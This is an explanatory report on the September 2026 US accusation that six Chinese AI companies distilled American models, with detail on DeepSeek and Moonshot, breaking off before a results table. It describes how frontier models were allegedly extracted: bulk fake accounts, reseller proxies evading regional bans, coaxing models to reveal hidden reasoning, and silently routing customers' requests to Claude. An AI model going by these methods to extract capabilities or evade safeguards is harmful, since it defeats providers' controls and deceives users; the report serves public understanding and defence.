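# The six Chinese AI companies the United States accused of copying American models in September 2026

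## What the US agencies alleged, and the terms needed to follow it

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of training their artificial intelligence (AI) models on the outputs of American models without permission. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks; and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They made the accusation in joint cybersecurity advisory AA26-251A, whose title begins *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies normally use these advisories to warn network defenders about hackers.

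The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also builds AI; the other five mainly develop AI models. According to the agencies, the six have "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word, and an exchange is a request to a model and its reply. The tokens allegedly came from four families of frontier models, the most capable available at a given time: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

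For each company, the agencies list the American models it allegedly drew on and the skills it sought, such as software engineering or legal writing, but they give few numbers. They also claim that copying is the "critical core" of how the six develop AI, which goes much further than saying that copying took place.

The agencies direct their accusation at the companies and are more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker charge than direction, since officials can know of a practice without ordering or funding it, and "likely" weakens the charge further. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis on a cybersecurity news site, points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and offered the awareness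 as an inference. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Much of the rest is advice to the American companies. The agencies want them to watch for abnormal patterns of use and share what they find with one another. They also want the companies to "subtly alter" the answers that suspected copiers receive, without telling the account holder. SecureWorld and The Next Web both criticized this last recommendation because an ordinary heavy user could be mistaken for a copier and get worse answers with no way of finding out.

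### Distillation

The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at word problems. Its engineers ask the teacher what a buyer pays for an $80 coat if the shop takes 25 per cent off and then adds 10 per cent tax. The teacher returns a worked solution: 25 per cent of $80 is $20, which leaves $60; 10 per cent of $60 is $6, so the buyer pays $66. The engineers store the question and solution together as a training example. Training software then adjusts the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the student assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's solution.

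In symbols, let x be the question and y₁ … y_T the tokens of the solution. The software changes the student's parameters θ so as to reduce

−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

a quantity that falls towards zero as the student comes to predict the teacher's text with certainty. One example changes almost nothing. After a few hundred thousand varied ones the student can often solve new problems by the same steps, and nobody has had to pay experts to write the solutions.

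The student's owner never obtains the teacher's parameters this way. An outside customer usually gets only the teacher's text, while a lab that owns both models can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

The accusers use "distillation" to cover more than this textbook case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude to grade answers and to generate tasks for their own models to practise on. The student model then learns from Claude's judgements about which answers are good, or from working on problems Claude supplied, and does not have to imitate Claude's sentences.

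Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The agencies' announcement, which Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* appears to reprint, also describes the method as valid. A company may also distil someone else's model if the licence allows it. It is therefore odd that the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, because OpenAI released that model for anyone to download under a permissive licence.

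Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines illicit distillation more narrowly, as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model without authorisation. "Illicit" is the accusers' word, and it does not distinguish breaches of a company's terms of use from fraud, such as paying with a stolen credit card. Some cases fit the definition badly. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports finding several collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A lab that trained on one of those would be distilling Claude without having opened an account.

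### Models, parameters and stages of training

Claude, Gemini and the leading GPT models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the owner's service or an authorised cloud provider. Programs use these models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests and returns replies. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under the terms of a licence, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Quartz (2026).

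The distinction matters to the dispute because a company cannot recall an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads a student model gets whatever it gained from its teacher. Anthropic argues that this increases the danger, since a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping with, say, biological weapons. In September Anthropic also reported, from its own experiments, that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gave no figures for this claim. Anthropic competes with the companies it is describing, and their models often cost users much less.

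Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, are used for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters in total and 40 billion active needs enough memory to hold the full trillion, but its computation for each token is close to that of an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model. Total size therefore gives some indication of how much a model can store and what hardware it needs, while active size is a better guide to the cost of running it. Comparing one company's total count with another's active count is not meaningful.

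Developers build these models in two broad stages. In pre-training, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens of general material. Post-training then uses much less data to teach the model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. One form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, as in the coat problem. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training software rewards good results.

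The "billions of tokens" that the agencies describe could not replace pre-training, which takes trillions, so a company that took them would still have had to build the underlying model some other way. But they could supply a great deal of post-training. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI list are also consistent with post-training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, coding, and "agentic" functions, meaning the use of software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The charge is still significant because those skills are most of what customers now pay for.

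The most useful output for training a student model is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that current models produce before answering a hard question. A student trained on this reasoning can pick up the method as well as the answer. Partly for this reason, US providers often hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. Some of the alleged campaigns got American models to write out this hidden reasoning anyway.

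### Reaching models that are not sold in China

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, citing national security. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Chinese companies still gained access, partly through subsidiaries registered abroad. From September 2025, Anthropic also barred any business more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that business operates. The allegations are largely about how companies got around these restrictions.

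According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies sent some requests through ordinary APIs, some through cloud providers, and some through aggregators. Aggregators offer many developers' models through one connection, which strips out information about who is sending the requests. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat price, so a team that uses it to the limit pays far less per token than it would through the API. The companies allegedly used very large numbers of false accounts as well. Anthropic counted about 24,000 behind the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, and in one case found a single reseller running more than 20,000 at once.

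The agencies call those resellers transfer stations, from the Chinese *zhongzhuanzhan*. A transfer station uses a server outside China to forward a customer's request to the American provider, as though it came from a permitted place, and to pass back the reply. The customer pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app. Prices run as low as a tenth of the official rate, according to Qian, and the resellers advertise openly.

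Qian's main point is that the labs are a small part of the resellers' market, whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary software developers who want a better coding assistant. Washington and Anthropic instead treat the resellers as something that a few labs use to extract American models. Qian's account doesn't show that the labs are innocent, but it does mean that many requests from fake accounts are weak evidence of copying on their own, because most people who use such accounts are not training a rival to Claude.

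The same pool of accounts can also carry many customers' traffic. One reseller that Anthropic investigated in 2026 was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore needs more than the account to identify which company a request came from. In February it said it had identified the companies with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. These methods are reasonable, but outsiders can't check the matching because the records are Anthropic's.

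Resellers can also sell their users' conversations. Every request and reply passes through the reseller's server, and a log of a professional using Claude to fix real software is excellent post-training material. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers made their money by selling these logs, though Qian could not verify who was buying them. A few months later, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company first known for facial recognition, had trained on conversations bought from data vendors. Anthropic also alleged that some labs had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the results.

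Qian reports that researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 resellers in this market and found that many quietly substituted other models for the ones they advertised. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, while Google's own service scored about 84. A lab buying cheap "Claude" outputs might therefore have trained on outputs from a much weaker model. The agencies allege that the companies run quality checks on what they receive, which would catch some of the substitutions.

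### Who accused whom

The advisory came after seven months of narrower accusations. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Google disclosed a 100,000-query attack on Gemini, as Lawfare noted. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

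The White House took up the subject on 23 April, in a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He named no company in the memo, and he did not accuse the Chinese state in the passages that reporters and analysts quoted, though Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the culprits as "China-backed". The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*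 (2026).

In a June letter to two senators, which Reuters obtained, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had yet seen (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In a post on X on 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to build Kimi K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

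| Date (2026) | Accuser | Companies named | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, letter to House members (Defense One) | DeepSeek | no figure reported |
| 23 February | Anthropic, public post | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | over 16 million |
| 23 April | White House memo (Just Security) | none | none |
| 10 June | Anthropic, letter to two senators (Freifeld) | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
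| 22 July | White House, post by Kratsios (SiliconANGLE) | Moonshot | no figure reported |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI, advisory | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | "millions" |
| September | Anthropic, threat report | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | about 190 million, for the five companies with a count |

The figures in the last column cannot be added together. Anthropic's June letter covers 22 April to 5 June, and its September count for Alibaba covers May to July, so both probably include some of the same exchanges.

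The seven rows are also not independent of one another. Three come from Anthropic, and the White House's July charge concerns an Anthropic model. Some of the advisory seems to come from Anthropic too. For instance, the agencies report that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which Anthropic had published in February. Just Security observed that, before the advisory, the debate rested on disclosures by the labs that considered themselves the victims. Anthropic has a policy interest as well as a commercial one, since it campaigns for limits on chip exports to China and has cited distillation as a reason to keep them. But the agencies' lists for GPT, Gemini and Grok cannot have come from Anthropic's logs, so the agencies must have had another source for at least those models.

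The two September lists also name different companies. Anthropic's includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies left out. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi took conversations between users and its own MiMo models, replayed them through Claude and kept the results as training data, in more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April. The agencies named StepFun and say it distilled several Claude models, but Anthropic did not name it. Timing may explain the omission, since Anthropic's September report covers campaigns it detected after February 2026 and the agencies date StepFun's activity to between late 2025 and early 2026. No American AI company had publicly accused StepFun in the earlier disclosures either, so the case against it relies more on the agencies' word than the cases against the other five do.

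## DeepSeek: the low-cost pioneer and the dispute over its training data

DeepSeek was the first of the six companies that American AI developers accused of copying. OpenAI suspected it in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. Until 2026, High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work and DeepSeek took no outside venture capital, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

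In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which were considering investments of about 10 billion and 5 billion yuan respectively. A source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that the deal valued DeepSeek at about $59.2 billion. That was roughly twice Moonshot's valuation and more than three times MiniMax's, but well below Z.AI's stock market value of $95 billion. Some observers had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round, but it did not. State-backed institutions joined a further round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

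DeepSeek has narrower aims than the other five companies. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent. DeepSeek also publishes a good deal about how it builds its models, so outsiders can test some of the accusations against it.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, in December 2024. The company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives results from the company's own tests. V3 scored 90.2 per cent on competition mathematics problems, against 78.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.6 for GPT-4o. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, it solved 42.0 per cent of the problems, behind Claude's 50.8 and ahead of GPT-4o's 38.8.

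R1 followed in January 2025. It uses the same base model as V3, with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Its release sent American share prices down sharply. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a news report reprinted from *Nature*.

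DeepSeek then kept improving both models under similar names. It released V3-0324 in March 2025 (*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, 2025), followed by R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the finished V3.2 in December. The agencies name "V3" and "R1" in their accusation without giving a version, so it is unclear which releases they mean.

DeepSeek's leading models at the time of the advisory were the V4 line, which comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion with 13 billion active. DeepSeek pre-trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively, more than twice as many as V3, and anyone can download the parameters. Both models can work with a million tokens of text at once. This normally takes a lot of computation and memory, because a model has to refer back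 to earlier text for every new token it writes. V4 stores the earlier text in compressed form. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for earlier text.

DeepSeek estimated in its technical report on the two models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best American models by about three to six months. It rated V4-Pro level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 on tasks that need software tools. In an internal test, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5.

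On 10 September, two days after the advisory, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it said beat V4-Pro on both performance and cost. The new model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent customers' V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charged them the new model's rates. Prices halve outside peak hours. DeepSeek released the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. The licence does not forbid training a rival model on V4.1-Flash's outputs, a use the American companies forbid for their own models.

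Chips are DeepSeek's main constraint. The company trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 and R1 mainly on the same chip. The United States banned the sale of the H800 to China in 2023. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". By December 2026, DeepSeek was running V4.1-Flash for customers on Huawei's Ascend chips and had published the code it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

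### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's reputation for low costs comes mostly from one table in the V3 report. The company counted the hours its H800 chips ran and multiplied the total by $2, the hourly rental price it assumed for each chip.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
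| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3's pre-training needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That comes to about 340 trillion operations a second on each chip over 2.664 million chip hours. This is about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit calculations, and about a sixth of its rated speed for the less precise 8-bit calculations that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Large training runs often reach similar fractions. Anyone can confirm the parameter count by downloading the model, but the token count comes only from DeepSeek.

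The $5.576 million is what the final training run would have cost at the assumed rental rate, but DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The V3 report states that the figure leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it contributed). The table also has no line for salaries or acquiring data.

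Many people who repeated the number left out these qualifications. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for GPT-4o, without noting what the smaller figure excludes. Scientific American describes the smaller figure as what the company spent to make the base model. DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning that model into R1 at only $294,000.

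In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also call the figure misleading, in their case because it excludes "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". If DeepSeek did train V3 on the outputs of American models, the figure does omit a cost, but probably a small one if "cost" means what DeepSeek paid. For example, 10 billion tokens at $10 per million, about what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, would have cost $100,000, less than 2 per cent of the published figure. Buying through resellers would have been cheaper still.

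The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model. That could be far more, but they give no estimate, and it would measure what DeepSeek saved. The $5.6 million does mislead anyone who takes it for the cost of building V3 from nothing, but the better reason is that it excludes the years of research and failed experiments that came first, as the V3 report itself says.

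### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek's account of R1 matters to the dispute because the central method needs no teacher. The company started with an experimental model called R1-Zero. It took V3's base model, which had been through pre-training only, and gave it problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions to imitate. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a program rewards those that match the known result or, for code, pass the tests. Each answer then receives a score relative to its group,

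Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. If one answer out of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right answer more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less so. Over many problems R1-Zero began to check its own work and to change approach when stuck, although nobody had shown it examples of either, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods.

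R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built the public R1 in stages, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the V3 base model on chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning. It collected the resulting model's reasoning, filtered it heavily and added about 200,000 examples that did not involve reasoning, for a total of 800,000. It then started again from the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on these examples and applied reinforcement learning again.

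DeepSeek could have used a teacher model's outputs at more than one stage of R1's training. The first collection of chains of thought came "from different sources", including R1-Zero outputs that people had corrected. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes the data for the reinforcement learning that followed as unknown. The 200,000 other examples could also have included a teacher model's outputs.

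The company is more specific about V3, for which it says it made 1.5 million post-training examples. By its account, the reasoning examples came from an internal version of R1. The examples of creative writing, role-play and simple questions came from V2.5, an older DeepSeek model, and people checked those answers. The account mentions no American model, but outsiders cannot verify it because DeepSeek has not released the examples.

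V4's post-training does use distillation, and DeepSeek describes it openly. The company trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then used the specialists as teachers for one combined model. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its probabilities for each next token so as to reduce

Σ p_student log (p_student / p_teacher),

with the sum running over every token that could come next. This requires the teacher's full probabilities and not just its text, so the teachers at this stage must have been models that DeepSeek could run itself. The specialists had teachers of a kind too, since each began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from its field. If American outputs went into V4, that is the likeliest place.

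### OpenAI's accusations and DeepSeek's answer

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained the model on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI renewed the accusation in its February 2026 letter to House members. It has still not published the number of exchanges or accounts involved, or explained publicly how it identified DeepSeek, so its case is harder to assess than Anthropic's.

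DeepSeek replied most fully in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In documents released with it, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including whatever AI-generated text was already there.

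Two researchers whom *Nature* interviewed found the rebuttal fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Tunstall's point is strong evidence that DeepSeek had no need to copy, but much weaker evidence that it didn't, since a company in a hurry might copy anyway to save time.

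The denial, as reported, also covers only reasoning examples and OpenAI's models. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used GPT's answers to teach other skills, such as legal writing, or used another company's model as a judge. It also came five months before Anthropic's first accusation, so it does not address that accusation. DeepSeek had not responded to Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February 2026, and it did not answer requests for comment on the advisory.

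### Testing the agencies' list against release dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The table lists each model's public release date and the first version of V3 or R1 released after it.

| Model on the list | Public release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | original V3, December 2024 |
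| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | original V3, or R1-0528 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if GPT-4.1 nano | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
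| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

OpenAI has never sold a product called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", so the table shows the products the agencies most likely meant.

Nine of the twelve models came out after the original R1, so they cannot have helped to train it or the original V3. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini were available in time. For the original R1 and V3, the agencies' list therefore supports roughly what OpenAI already suspected in January 2025. This also weakens the charge about the $5.6 million. That figure describes the training of the original V3, which ended in 2024, so anything DeepSeek took from Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 could not have been part of its cost.

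The obvious defence of the agencies is that they were using "V3" and "R1" as family names. DeepSeek released four updates to those models between March and September 2025, counting the experimental V3.2, and the finished V3.2 that December. If so, every model on the list came out early enough for at least one DeepSeek model to have trained on its outputs. Some of the gaps between releases are very short. R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4, which is hardly enough time to collect outputs and train on them, but V3.1 followed three months later and could have used them.

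This reading fixes only part of the problem. Grok 4, released in early July 2025, counts as mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, fit only loosely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, is too late. The family reading is also hard to reconcile with the advisory's description of R1 as "released in early 2025", which can only mean the original.

Perhaps the agencies merged a list of the models DeepSeek trained on with a list of every American model that accounts linked to DeepSeek had used, or they may have got the end date wrong. In either case, DeepSeek could still have distilled American models in 2025. But the three agencies issued the document jointly and based part of their case on this kind of detail, so it should not list a teacher model released after the period it describes.

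Using a model is also different from training on it. DeepSeek says in the V3 report that it ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o through their APIs to compare them with V3. Developers routinely make such comparisons, which involve sending a model thousands of test questions and recording its answers. An investigator who saw only the accounts and the model names could mistake this for distillation, although the agencies say they also saw specific skills being targeted. Their list does not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Claude model that DeepSeek acknowledges using in 2024.

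The skills fit the later updates better than the original R1. The agencies mention legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering, coaching and the use of tools, but not mathematics, the subject for which R1 became known. Training material for the skills they mention could have gone into the original R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples, but a company would also want it when turning a strong reasoning model into a useful general assistant.

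### Anthropic's counts and the rerouted requests

In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1 per cent of the total for the three companies it named that day. Anthropic said that the accounts involved had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and that it had used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. If this is true, it is much better evidence than the use of a reseller alone. Anthropic did not give dates for the exchanges or say which DeepSeek model they helped to train.

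Anthropic described three kinds of exchanges. In the first, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, producing a chain of thought to train on. In the second, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In the third, DeepSeek asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

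In its second disclosure, a September report, Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. This was about 80 times the February total, though how much such counts prove about training is a separate question. DeepSeek allegedly also recovered the full text of Claude's hidden reasoning.

Anthropic alleges that many of these exchanges began with DeepSeek's own customers. Programmers often use an AI model through a separate coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the independent OpenCode, and these tools can be set to use DeepSeek's models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of such a tool, selected some of the users who had one, and passed their requests to Claude Opus. The customers received Claude's answers believing they were DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek collected the exchanges for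 training. Anthropic makes a similar charge against Moonshot.

The requests exposed sensitive material to an American company. One came from an employee of a Chinese technology firm and contained the plans and organisation of a flagship AI programme. Another contained working login details for a Russian government database and came from a technician handling data for an agency tied to the Ministry of Defence. Others came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's users in general had "likely" not been told, and that the technology firm "almost certainly" had not.

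Anthropic can see the requests that reach Claude, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for requests addressed to DeepSeek arriving there. It cannot see as easily what happens inside DeepSeek, and it does not explain how it learned that the company was sorting its customers by the tool they used. It also does not say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges DeepSeek kept for training and how many simply served a customer. DeepSeek was short of chips and could have been using Claude partly to keep up with demand. That would still deceive customers and break Anthropic's terms, but it would not be distillation unless the exchanges were also used for training.

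If the charge is true, anyone who tested DeepSeek's hosted models through one of these coding tools in July may have been testing Claude instead. Tests on a downloaded copy of the model would not be affected.

The July exchanges cannot have gone into the versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash that DeepSeek had already released by then. They could have gone into V4.1-Flash, which came out in September. DeepSeek credits that model's gains to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not name V4.1-Flash or any other DeepSeek model as the one trained on the exchanges.

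## Moonshot AI: Kimi K3 and the charge that it learned from Claude

Moonshot AI released its largest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Six days later the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 with outputs from Claude Fable 5. This was the first time the White House had publicly named one of the six companies. Both models' release dates are public, so outsiders can check at least part of the accusation.

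Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China, according to Gordon's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Alibaba therefore has a stake in a company that competes with its own Qwen models, and the agencies accuse both companies. In May 2026 Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Its financial adviser put annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts, at more than $200 million.

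That revenue had reached $300 million by June, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper by a Bank of Italy economist. In the days after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, about 100 times that revenue.

### From K2 to K3

Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. The first version answered without writing a chain of thought. It still scored 75.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 74.9 for Claude 4 Opus and 66.3 for GPT-4.1, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). A reasoning version, K2 Thinking, followed later that year.

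Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and K2.6 on 20 April, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models can identify who wrote a text. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that K2.5 accepts images as well as text and that Moonshot published the model's parameters.

K3 is much larger. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and can work with a million tokens at once. Some news reports put the total at 2.7 trillion, probably because the more exact figure is 2.78 trillion.

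Moonshot changed the design as well as the size. In three out of every four layers, K3 keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back over all the earlier text for each new token. As each token arrives, the layer lets parts of the summary fade and adds the new information. Moonshot calls this Kimi Delta Attention. The remaining layers look back over the whole text in the usual way, because a fixed-size summary loses some detail.

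K3 also changes how layers pass information to one another. In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total, which gradually dilutes the contributions of early layers. K3's layers can vary how much they take from different groups of earlier ones. Moonshot says that these changes, with a sparser mixture of experts and better training data, make training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2.

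Moonshot had published both ideas shortly before K3, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The company cannot have learned them by distilling Claude, because customers see only the text a model writes, not its design. That reasoning does not apply to post-training, which the technical report describes in three stages, according to arxiviq's newsletter summary, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and finally combined the specialists into one model.

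DeepSeek combined its V4 specialists in much the same way, and in both cases the teachers in the last stage must have been models the company ran itself. Moonshot could have used Claude's outputs earlier, as examples for fine-tuning or as tasks and grades for reinforcement learning.

### How good K3 is, and who may use it

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), compares the model with its main American rivals. A selection of the results follows.

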